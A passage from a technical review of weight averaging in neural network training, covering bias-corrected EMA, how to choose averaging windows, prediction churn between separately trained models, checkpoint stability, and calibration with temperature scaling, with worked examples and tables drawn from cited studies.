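Instead of shortening the window, Block and Zhang add a correction for the lag. Their method, the bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA), comes from the quadratic loss. Suppose a single weight moves towards a minimum at μ without noise, at a rate d·(μ − w). Adding up this movement from time 0 to T gives

w(T) − w(0) = d·T·(μ − average of w)

and therefore

μ = average of w + (w(T) − w(0))/(d·T)

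The average weight and the distance travelled are enough to calculate the minimum before the weight reaches it. For example, let d = 1 and T = 1, with the weight starting at 10 and the minimum at 0. The weight ends at 3.68 and its average is 6.32, so the plain average is further from the minimum than the final weight. Adding the correction, 3.68 − 10 = −6.32, to the average gives exactly 0.

With noise, the estimate is correct on average, and Block and Zhang prove that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller expected squared error. But it requires the curvature in every direction, which is too expensive to compute for a language model. The practical version uses one number for all directions:

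corrected weights = avg(t) + c(t)·(w(t) − w(0))

Both c(t) and 1−α(t), the share of the newest weights in the average, shrink as powers of t, so the averaging window grows during training. The program has to store the starting weights as well as the average. It can also start averaging later, in which case w(0) is the set of weights at that point.

A single c(t) can't fit every direction. In the example above, twice the right correction would move the estimate from 6.32 to −6.32, as far from the minimum as before. The correction also assumes that the weights move from w(0) towards one fixed minimum. This is more plausible for fine-tuning, where the weights start close to a good solution, than for training from random weights.

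BEMA outperformed a plain EMA in fine-tuning tests that included Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Block and Zhang scored the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. BEMA reduces lag but still needs tuning, because users must choose both the averaging window and how fast c(t) shrinks.

### Windows in recent work

The next table expresses windows from different studies as a share of training. For growing averages it gives the relative length.

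| Study | Task | Window as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Morales-Brotons and colleagues | Image classification | 10%, the longest tested |
| Karras and colleagues | Image generation, no guidance, by FID | 4% to 13.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Image generation | 2.5% at 400,000 steps, 1.25% at 800,000 |
| Meterez and colleagues | Language model training | 5% |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Seven benchmark tasks | About 0.5% |

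Ajroldi and colleagues report a best window of around 1% of training for an equal-weight average, which has about the same lag and noise as an EMA with half that window. They measured how soon the average reached a target score. This favours short windows because the model is still improving at that point, so lag does more harm. They also found that a broad range of windows worked well, especially on scan reconstruction and molecular property prediction.

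The 1% rule would have given too short a window for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. An EMA with a 500-step window, or 0.6% of that run, was one percentage point less accurate than the EMA with an 8,000-step window. The two studies differ in optimiser, data and measure of success, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

Hu and colleagues took α = 0.9999 from the standard recipe for their image generator but used smaller batches, so their window covered fewer images than the recipe's. It was also shorter than the best lengths that Karras and colleagues found without guidance. A longer window might have improved the EMA and narrowed its gap to Schedule-Free, whose averaging window grows with training. The experiments do not test this, and the two generators differ in architecture and learning-rate schedule.

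### A procedure

These results do not support one best value of α, but they narrow the search enough for a single training run to settle it:

1. Choose a few windows as shares of the planned run, such as 1%, 3% and 10%. For a run of 100,000 steps, these are 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps.
2. Convert each window into a decay rate with α = 1 − T/window, where T is the number of steps between updates. With an update every 10 steps, the rates are 0.99, 0.9967 and 0.999.
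3. Keep one average for each rate, with a warm-up, or save growing averages for reconstruction after training.
4. Recompute the batch-norm statistics of each average before comparing them, if the network has batch norm. Otherwise the comparison will favour short windows for the wrong reason.
5. Compare the averages on held-out data at several points in training, with the same measure and settings as in the intended use. If the longest or shortest window wins clearly, extend the range in that direction.

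If the batch size is later multiplied by κ, changing the decay rate from α to α^κ keeps the chosen averaging window at the same number of images. A model with an EMA teacher must be trained separately for each decay rate, because the teacher's α affects the online weights.

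## Agreement between separately trained models

Two networks trained with the same recipe on the same data can be equally accurate and still classify many inputs differently. In image classification, weight EMAs from separate runs disagree much less than the online networks do, and the EMAs' slightly higher accuracy explains little of this reduction. It is still unclear how much of the reduction comes from averaging and how much from stopping training earlier.

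### Why two runs disagree

Each training run starts from random weights, processes the images in a random order and usually alters them at random. The loss has many low points, so runs that differ in these random choices end at different solutions that fit the training data about equally well.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 five times in each of several settings to see which random choices make runs disagree. On CPUs, two runs predicted different classes for 8.0% of the test images. Giving all runs the same starting weights lowered this to 5.7%, while fixing only the sequence of images left it at 7.9%. Fixing both removed the disagreement. On GPUs, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, the weights of runs with both fixed diverged within 100 steps, and the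 runs still disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

According to Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), other studies rank the sources of randomness differently. This may be because training amplifies almost any difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of the starting weights causes as much disagreement as a new run. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

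Jordan also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, and found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. For two runs picked at random, the chance that exactly one is right about the first image is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%.

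Runs that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Picking the best of many runs therefore gives a model hardly better than the average run, and two runs that disagree on thousands of images can be equally good.

### Replacing a deployed model

Disagreement becomes a practical problem when an organisation retrains a model that people already rely on. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a lender, whose more accurate credit model can still refuse applicants the old model would have accepted, and a clinic, whose new model can change the treatment a patient receives.

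The accuracies of two models do not determine how many decisions will change when one replaces the other. If the old model is right on 90% of cases and the new one on 91%, the new model may differ only on the 1% of cases it corrects. But if the two models make mistakes on entirely different cases, they differ on 10% + 9% = 19%.

Disagreement also makes a new model more expensive to test. Bahri and Jiang explain in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) that companies often compare a candidate with the current model in live experiments and pay people to judge the cases where the two differ. Other software may also depend on the old model's particular outputs, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changes to them can disrupt that software without improving accuracy.

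### Churn and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Churn is the share of test inputs on which two models predict different classes:

churn = (number of inputs with different predicted classes) / (number of inputs)

It depends only on each model's top class. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares all the class probabilities. For probabilities p from one model and q from the other, let m = (p + q)/2. Then

JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), with KL(p‖m) = Σ p_c·ln(p_c/m_c)

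where the sum runs over the classes c. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, if the models put all their probability on different classes.

Churn and JS divergence can give different results. With two classes, if one model gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, the predicted class changes and the example counts as churn, though the JS divergence is only 0.0002. If the models instead give 0.9 and 0.1 and 0.6 and 0.4, they predict the same class, so there is no churn, but the JS divergence is 0.063. A system that uses only the predicted class needs low churn, while one that uses the probabilities, for example to rank cases, also needs low divergence.

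### The link between churn and accuracy

If two models predict different classes for an image, at least one of them is wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use this fact to prove that

churn ≤ error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2

Two perfect models therefore have no churn. Two imperfect models can also have none if they make exactly the same mistakes, so the bound gives only the maximum churn.

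The churn between two ordinary runs is often close to the error rate of a single run. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) showed that churn tracks even small changes in test error across several networks and datasets, so it can be used to estimate the error without labels. The theory behind this relation depends on calibration.

### Churn with and without averaging

Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained each network three times with different random seeds and compared the runs in pairs. The table compares the online networks at the end of training with the averaged models from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. The averaged models use α = 0.998 and recomputed batch-norm statistics.

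| Network and data | Online accuracy | EMA accuracy | Online churn | EMA churn | Relative fall in churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.63% | 78.07% | 18.84% | 11.69% | 38% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.07% | 81.91% | 15.69% | 8.88% | 43% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.82% | 72.08% | 23.70% | 20.07% | 15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 95.46% | 3.78% | 2.71% | 28% |
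| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 66.03% | 67.06% | 29.36% | 15.35% | 48% |

Better accuracy cannot explain these reductions in churn. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy by 0.44 points and reduced churn by 7.15 points. If averaging had only corrected each model's predictions on 0.44% of the images and changed no others, churn could have fallen by at most 0.88 points. Most of the new agreement therefore comes from predictions that changed without improving overall accuracy. VGG-16's churn fell even though its accuracy also fell.

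Averaging also breaks the usual relation between churn and error. For ResNet-18, it lowers the error rate only slightly, from 22.4% for the online model to 21.9%, but lowers churn from 18.8% to 11.7%. Using the disagreement between two runs to estimate the averaged model's error rate would therefore give a figure about 10 percentage points too low.

Two networks can agree and both be wrong. Each averaged ResNet-18 misclassifies 21.9% of the images, and two of them disagree on 11.7%, so they must give the same wrong class to at least 10.2%. For the online networks, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 3.5%.

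The JS divergence also fell in all five comparisons, from 0.32 to 0.09 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The size of these values is hard to interpret, though, because the online networks on Tiny-ImageNet have a value of 0.85, above the maximum of 0.69 nats. Measuring in bits would raise the maximum to 1, but an average of 0.85 would still be implausible for networks that agree on the class of 71% of the images. The study may have scaled the measure differently. The improvement also depends on when training stops. On CIFAR-10, the averaged model from the epoch with the best accuracy had a higher divergence than the online network (0.034 against 0.017), although its churn was lower.

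Churn fell most on datasets with wrong training labels. On CIFAR-100N, it fell from 38.03% to 14.87%, though accuracy also rose by more than 8 points. On CIFAR-10N, it fell from 23.29% to 5.62%, but that comparison is less fair because the online networks came from epochs 111 to 118 of 200, when the learning rate was still high. Some of their disagreement was therefore noise that the rest of training might have removed.

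### What each change contributes

The averaged models differ from the online ones in several ways, and the study's appendix partly separates their effects. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an average with a moderate window and no recomputation of batch-norm statistics, stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy, had a churn of 14.27%. Recomputing the statistics and lengthening the window lowered it to 12.22%. Stopping at the epoch with the lowest loss, 8 to 27 epochs earlier, lowered it to 11.69%. The next table shows how many percentage points of churn each of the same three steps removed for every network.

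| Network and data | Averaging, stopped at best accuracy | Recomputation and longer window | Stopping at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.57 | 2.05 | 0.53 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4.07 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2.28 | 0.53 (window only) | 0.82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 9.52 | 3.17 | 1.32 |

Averaging accounts for the largest share in every row, but that column includes the effect of stopping 40 to 75 epochs before the end of training. The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Without recomputation, moving ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to the epoch with the lowest loss reduced churn by 1.03 points instead of 0.53. That model had a churn of 13.24%, 5.6 points lower than the online network's, with almost the same accuracy (77.69% compared with 77.63%).

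### How smoothing one run could align several

A weight EMA uses the weights of only one run, but it can make separate runs agree more often if each run adds its own random error to a shared tendency. Suppose the correct class leads another by 1 point on some image, and noise in the weights adds a random error to that lead with a standard deviation of 1. Each run then picks the wrong class 16% of the time, and two runs disagree 27% of the time. If averaging halves that standard deviation, these rates fall to 2.3% and 4.4%.

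VGG-16 is a fairly clean test of this explanation because it has no batch norm. At the epochs with the lowest loss, churn was 22.12% for averages with windows of 1,000 to 2,000 steps and 20.07% for those with a window of 8,000 steps. The stopping epochs were the same, so the longer window alone reduced churn by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly lower with the longer window, so fewer mistakes again can't explain the reduction.

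Noise reduction cannot fully explain the agreement between averaged networks from separate runs, because learning-rate decay also removes most of the noise from the online weights. By the end of a full run, the average and the online network are nearly identical, so two averages must disagree about as much as two online networks. Averages taken 50 epochs earlier disagree much less. Something in the last part of training therefore seems to increase disagreement between runs.

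The memorisation that begins at low learning rates could increase churn, because two networks may fit the same unusual training image in different ways that affect their predictions for similar test images. Consistent with this, churn falls especially far on CIFAR-100N, where there is most to memorise. If so, averaging lowers churn mainly by giving a usable model before memorisation begins.

No reported experiment separates the effect of averaging from that of stopping early. One could do so by taking the online networks at the epoch where the averaged models stop, lowering their learning rate to nearly zero over a few epochs, and measuring their churn. If ResNet-18's churn on CIFAR-100 fell to about 12%, early stopping would explain most of the reduction, whereas if it stayed near 19%, averaging would explain most of it.

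A short learning-rate decay does match averaging on other measures. The language model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained on 25 trillion tokens, with the learning rate decaying over the last 5 trillion. While the learning rate was constant, merging recent checkpoints raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. During the decay, this gain almost disappeared. These scores come from one run and don't measure churn between runs, but they show how much a comparison can change when the unaveraged model's learning rate is decayed.

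### Co-distillation

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also compare their results with co-distillation, a method that makes networks agree by training them together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues train two networks at once and minimise

loss of network 1 + loss of network 2 + β·[KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' class probabilities for the same image and β sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. After training they keep one of the networks. The reported churn is between networks from separate training sessions, which never influenced each other, so co-distillation also aligns runs that share no information.

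The design follows from another of their results. If a model's lead is the gap between its two highest class probabilities, two models can predict different classes only when the total difference between their probabilities is larger than the smaller of their leads. Training can therefore reduce churn by increasing the leads or by bringing the probabilities closer. On CIFAR-100, rewarding confident predictions lowered churn only from 26.77% to 25.62% at best. Co-distillation lowered it to 17.70%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 17.09%. Averaging probably reduces churn by bringing probabilities closer, since averaged models tend to be less confident than online ones.

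| Method | Network and data | Accuracy, before and after | Churn, before and after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-distillation | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.26% to 76.53% | 26.77% to 17.09% | 36% |
| Weight EMA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.63% to 78.07% | 18.84% to 11.69% | 38% |
| Co-distillation | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.97% to 94.63% | 5.72% to 4.21% | 26% |
| Weight EMA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.25% to 95.46% | 3.78% to 2.71% | 28% |

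Morales-Brotons and colleagues conclude that averaging does better than co-distillation, but the comparison is between results on different networks. ResNet-18 had lower churn to begin with, and the two methods reduced churn by almost the same proportion. Co-distillation also improved accuracy more. The clearest advantage of averaging is that it takes less computation, because co-distillation doubles the amount needed for training. Neither study tests the two methods on the same network, or together.

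Co-distillation has been tested on a wider range of data. On ImageNet, it reduced the churn of a 50-layer network from 15.22% to 11.05%. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) used an earlier version on Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks, and reduced the average difference between the predictions of two retrained models by 35%. An ensemble of two networks did about as well but takes more computation to run.

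### Models trained on different data

All the churn figures so far come from runs that share a training set, but a real update usually brings new data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, May 2026) measures how much predictions change when the training data change, and whether SWA reduces that change.

The experiments used nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples, each with two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. Ten small networks with two hidden layers were trained on each dataset. Each network had its own bootstrap sample, a set of the original size drawn at random with replacement. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the dataset's distinct examples, and two samples share about 40% of them. The SWA version averaged the weights saved after each of the last 15 epochs of a 30-epoch run.

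With ordinary training, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. The table shows churn for five of the datasets. Ensembles and bagging here both average the predictions of five networks, but an ensemble trains all five on one bootstrap sample, while bagging trains each on its own.

| Property to predict | Training examples | Ordinary training | SWA | Ensemble | Bagging |
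|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (DILI) | 304 | 16.8% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | 968 | 16.1% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Heat stability of porous materials (MOF-thermal) | 1,251 | 21.8% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Passage into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 1,300 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Mutations in bacteria (AMES) | 4,658 | 15.2% | 15.1% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

SWA changed churn by about half a point or less on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, heat stability, it reduced churn by more than that, and it also reduced churn by 3.0 and 4.0 points on two other train/test splits of the same data. Bagging reduced churn on every dataset, but it needs five times the computation of ordinary training.

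An ensemble of five networks with different starting weights should cancel much of the randomness of training, but on eight datasets it barely reduced churn. Nearly all of the disagreement on those datasets must therefore come from differences in the training data. This helps explain why SWA did so little, since averaging weights along one run cannot make up for examples that the run never saw. On the heat-stability data, the ensemble reduced churn by 4.6 points and SWA by 4.9, so training noise apparently played a larger part there.

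These results are therefore compatible with the large reductions on CIFAR-100, where only the random seed changed. These results also come from much smaller networks, and the experiments did not include a weight EMA with a tuned window and stopping epoch. Two bootstrap samples differ more than the old and new training sets in a typical update, which keeps most of the old examples. The benefit of averaging for such an update may lie between the benefits in the two studies, but neither study measured it.

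When bagging would take too much compute, Prastalo and Jablonka suggest training one extra network on a new bootstrap sample to find the predictions most likely to change. Reviewing the 30% of test examples with the least stable predictions caught 48% to 83% of the changes, depending on the dataset.

### Stability between checkpoints of one run

Predictions can also change between checkpoints of a single run. Averaging reduces these changes too, but they are a different problem from disagreement between runs, since two runs can each have stable predictions that differ from the other's.

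Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven language models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through training. Scores kept rising and falling in eight of nine types of task, all except translation. Many individual answers switched between right and wrong until late in training, and larger models were not consistently steadier. Averaging the weights of up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints reduced the switching and usually raised the mean score. *MaP* (2025) found that merging only 4 to 8 checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart, made most benchmark scores much steadier.

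Some of this steadiness comes from the overlap between successive averages. If the checkpoints are close together, the score of their average is roughly the average of their scores. Moving one checkpoint forward replaces only one of n members, so the score changes by about

(score of the newest checkpoint − score of the one dropped)/n

With n = 20, a 2-point difference between those checkpoints changes the averaged model's score by only 0.1 points. A smooth curve helps in choosing a checkpoint, but it is not evidence that a second run would give the same answers.

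### When outputs feed back into inputs

Small changes in the weights matter most when a model's output affects its next input. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn to control simulated bodies by imitating an expert. The training loss scores each action separately, but in use each action changes the position where the next one starts.

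Small differences between checkpoints' actions can compound over many steps. Suppose two nearby checkpoints take almost the same action at each step, but one's actions multiply any deviation from the intended path by 0.99 and the other's by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the first has shrunk the deviation to 0.00004 of its original size and the second has made it about 21,000 times as large. Block and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss of reward grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the error in each action is tiny.

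In the main example, a network learned to control a two-legged walker from 1,000 expert demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Its error on single actions fell smoothly during training, but the reward for a whole walk swung widely, sometimes between consecutive updates. Larger networks, standard regularisation and even an unlimited supply of new demonstrations did not stop the swings. A weight EMA greatly reduced the swings and did not lower the reward in any setting tested. Much larger batches and a sharp decay of the learning rate also helped, but slowed training considerably.

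They explain the benefit with a model in which the walker falls whenever a weight is too far from its best value. In the earlier one-weight example, with d = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the online weight is typically 0.23 from the minimum and an EMA with α = 0.999 is typically 0.022 away. If the walker falls beyond a distance of 0.1, the online weight fails about two thirds of the time and the average fails less than once in 100,000 checkpoints, though their training losses differ by only 0.026. Here averaging makes the model better as well as steadier, because it almost always keeps the weight within 0.1 of the minimum.

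Text generation has the same feedback, since each new word becomes part of the input for the next. Block and colleagues trained a language model with 270 million parameters on short children's stories and had it always choose the most likely next word. After 15,035 updates, the model continued one story with a boy and his dog fighting over a ball. After one more update, it had them share the ball, although the loss had hardly changed. A weight EMA made such jumps between checkpoints less common.

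## Calibration of the predicted probabilities

Models from different training runs can agree on a wrong prediction, so a user also needs to know how far to trust a single prediction. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Weight averaging usually improves the calibration of image classifiers, though less consistently than it improves their accuracy. In one test on a language model, it made calibration worse.

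### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are right. With finite data, few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure groups them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

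ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90% | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 2 | 40 | 60% | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. If all 100 predictions went into one bin, the mean confidence would be 78% and the accuracy 74%. The ECE would then be only 4 points, because the overconfidence in one group and the underconfidence in the other partly cancel.

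Too few bins hide errors in this way, while too many add noise. Morales-Brotons and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of images. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) explains that equal-count bins focus the measure on the confidence levels where a model makes most of its predictions. But 10,000 test images leave only 100 per bin. If the true accuracy in a bin is 75%, the measured accuracy differs from it by about 3.5 points on average by chance. A perfectly calibrated model with 78% accuracy could therefore show an ECE of up to about 3.3 points, or less if many of its predictions are nearly certain, so differences between ECE values near 3 points mean little.

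*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a low ECE can also be uninformative when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, a network with 95% accuracy that assigned 100% confidence to every image would have an ECE of only 5 points. If it assigned 95% to every image, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the mistakes.

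### Temperature scaling

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one number T, the temperature:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

With two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at temperature T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out images, and they assume that these images come from the same distribution as the test images.

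Temperatures above 1 correct overconfidence, the more common problem, and temperatures below 1 correct underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted an average temperature of 0.62 to underconfident networks that classify brain scans. This lowered the ECE from about 6.6 to 2.0 points for a vision transformer and from 7.2 to 1.6 for a ResNet-50.

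A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. If the model in the two-bin example chooses between two classes, T = 1.585 lowers its 90% confidence to 80%, which matches its accuracy, but also lowers its 60% confidence to 56%, further from the accuracy of 65%. The ECE falls from 8 to about 3.5 points.

### Results for image classifiers

Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared the final online networks with averages from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. The next table gives the ECEs for networks trained on 80% of the training images. The paper's main text describes these ECEs as test results, but its appendix labels them as results on the held-out 20%. The averages for the batch-norm networks use α = 0.998 and recomputed statistics, while those for VGG-16 use the decay rate that did best in each run.

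| Network and data | Online | EMA | Online, temperature-scaled | EMA, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.75 | 9.46 | 4.67 | 3.13 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.57 | 8.12 | 12.17 | 3.64 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 6.38 | 6.20 | 5.60 | 3.37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.58 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 12.62 | 8.88 | 3.35 | 3.57 |

Averaging the weights cut VGG-16's expected calibration error (ECE) by 60% with almost no change in accuracy. It made no clear difference to WideResNet, where the improvement was smaller than the variation in ECE between runs. Temperature scaling alone reduced ECE more than averaging alone on three of the five networks, and by the same amount on CIFAR-10. Using both gave the lowest ECE everywhere except on Tiny-ImageNet, where the online network with temperature scaling was slightly better.

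The appendix also gives test results for networks trained on all the training images, with α = 0.998 for every average.

| Network and data | Online | EMA | Online, temperature-scaled | EMA, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.47 | 7.96 | 7.16 | 5.77 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 19.06 | 5.66 | 15.85 | 3.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4.88 | 5.03 | 8.24 | 2.91 |
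| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.20 | 1.70 | 2.46 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 13.09 | 7.14 | 5.97 | 4.07 |

For WideResNet, the average is now no better than the online network before temperature scaling, but far better after it. The comparison after scaling exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because scaling raised the online network's ECE from 4.88 to 8.24. A well-fitted temperature should not do this, since T = 1 is always an option and leaves the logits unchanged. The paper's fitting procedure needs held-out images, and a run on all the training images leaves none. If the temperature was fitted on images that the network had already learned, it would be too low and make the network overconfident on new ones. It is fairer to compare the scaled average's ECE of 2.91 with the unscaled online network's 4.88.

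### Wrong labels and temperature

When some training labels were wrong, temperature scaling made the averaged models' calibration much worse. Their test ECE rose from 3.14 to 11.32 on CIFAR-100N and from 17.62 to 31.77 on CIFAR-10N. Morales-Brotons and colleagues do not explain why, but the cause may be the held-out images used to fit the temperature. These images come from the training set, so about 40% of their labels are wrong too, and the temperature is fitted to make the model's confidence match those labels.

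The numbers for CIFAR-10N fit this explanation. The averaged model trained on 80% of the images had a reported accuracy of 85.6%. Even a perfect classifier would match only about 60% of the noisy labels, so the scoring must have used correct ones. The same model would match about 0.6 × 85.6% = 51% of the noisy labels, plus the few wrong ones it happened to reproduce. A temperature that lowered its mean confidence to 51% would leave a gap of about 34 points from its true accuracy, which is close to the reported ECE of 31.0 after scaling.

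On CIFAR-10N, the unscaled average was probably already underconfident because it had learned from the same wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, the final online network had memorised its labels and become overconfident, so lowering its confidence reduced its test ECE from 24.76 to 17.10. Anyone who trains on unreliable labels needs a held-out set with checked labels to fit the temperature.

### Recompute first, then fit the temperature

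Recomputing the batch-norm statistics and lengthening the averaging window raised the test ECE of ResNet-18 from 6.86 to 7.96 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.94 to 7.14 on Tiny-ImageNet, although both models became more accurate. The stale statistics had probably been offsetting some of the models' overconfidence. Stale statistics shrink the signal, which usually makes a network less confident, as a softmax temperature above 1 does. Recomputing them restores the signal, so the overconfidence returns.

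If this is right, a fitted temperature should remove most of the difference, and it does. After scaling, the ECE is 5.20 without recomputation and 5.77 with it on CIFAR-100, and 3.93 and 4.07 on Tiny-ImageNet. On the other two batch-norm networks, recomputation and a longer window lowered the ECE even before scaling, from 6.52 to 5.03 for WideResNet and from 2.03 to 1.70 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so we can't tell from it whether those averages were underconfident before these changes.

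The temperature therefore has to be fitted last, after the batch-norm statistics are recomputed. Suppose stale statistics shrink all the logits to 0.8 of their proper size, and the best temperature for the shrunken logits is 1.2. Recomputation makes the logits 1.25 times larger, so the best temperature becomes 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Keeping 1.2 would leave the model overconfident. In a real network the logits do not all change by the same factor, which is another reason to refit the temperature instead of converting it. A new α or stopping epoch also requires a new fit.

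*DisTaC* (2025) similarly recommends applying temperature scaling after merging models trained on different tasks. Current merging methods work best when the source models are overconfident, so calibrating them first lowers the merged model's accuracy.

### Is the average calibrated because it resembles an ensemble?

Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest that an average of weights from different times expresses uncertainty better because it represents diverse solutions. Averaging predictions does express uncertainty, since the mean prediction is less confident where the members of an ensemble disagree. But averaged weights only approximate that mean, and in the earlier one-weight example they were more confident than the ensemble (0.73 against 0.69). This is because the curve that turns a logit into a probability flattens above 0.5, so averaging before applying the curve gives a more confident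 prediction than averaging afterwards.

Checkpoints of one run also give less diverse predictions than independently trained networks, because they typically stay in one region of low loss, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

*Model soups* (2022) directly compared averaging weights with averaging predictions, using several copies of the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with the same settings but different random seeds. Both methods improved accuracy, but only averaging predictions improved calibration. This is evidence against the idea that averaging weights improves calibration as an ensemble does, although the weights came from separate fine-tuning runs, whereas an exponential moving average uses weights from a single run.

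### Stopping before the loss overfits

Earlier stopping has better support. Guo and colleagues found that a network can overfit the loss without overfitting the error rate. Once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. On new images, this confidence increases the loss from the remaining mistakes. In a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

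A weight EMA reaches good accuracy before this phase, so training can stop earlier. Morales-Brotons and colleagues evaluated averages at two epochs of the same runs, with the same α and recomputed batch-norm statistics, so their results allow a partial test.

| Network and data | ECE at the best-accuracy epoch | ECE at the lowest-loss epoch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8.99 | 7.96 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 12.29 | 5.66 |
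| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 6.78 | 5.03 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8.31 | 7.14 |

The earlier epoch gave the lower ECE in all five cases. For VGG-16, stopping about 30 epochs earlier more than halved it. Averaging itself may also lower the ECE. At VGG-16's lowest-loss epochs, a longer averaging window reduced it from 9.10 to 5.66, and batch-norm statistics can't explain the difference because this network has none. It is unknown how well calibrated an online network from the same epochs would be after a short learning-rate decay.

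Lower loss does not always mean better calibration, though. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which a correction after training can remove, and refinement error, which remains and reflects how well the model separates cases it is likely to get right from those it isn't. The two errors reach their minimums at different times, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimises neither. The paper proposes fitting a simple recalibration at each evaluation, stopping where the recalibrated loss is lowest, and calibrating the final model. The same rule could apply to an averaged model, with temperature scaling as the recalibration.

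For the WideResNet, averaging lowered the test loss from 0.78 to 0.64 but left the ECE unchanged, so the improvement was probably mostly in refinement. That would explain why the averaged network did so well after temperature scaling corrected its confidence.

### Flatness and calibration

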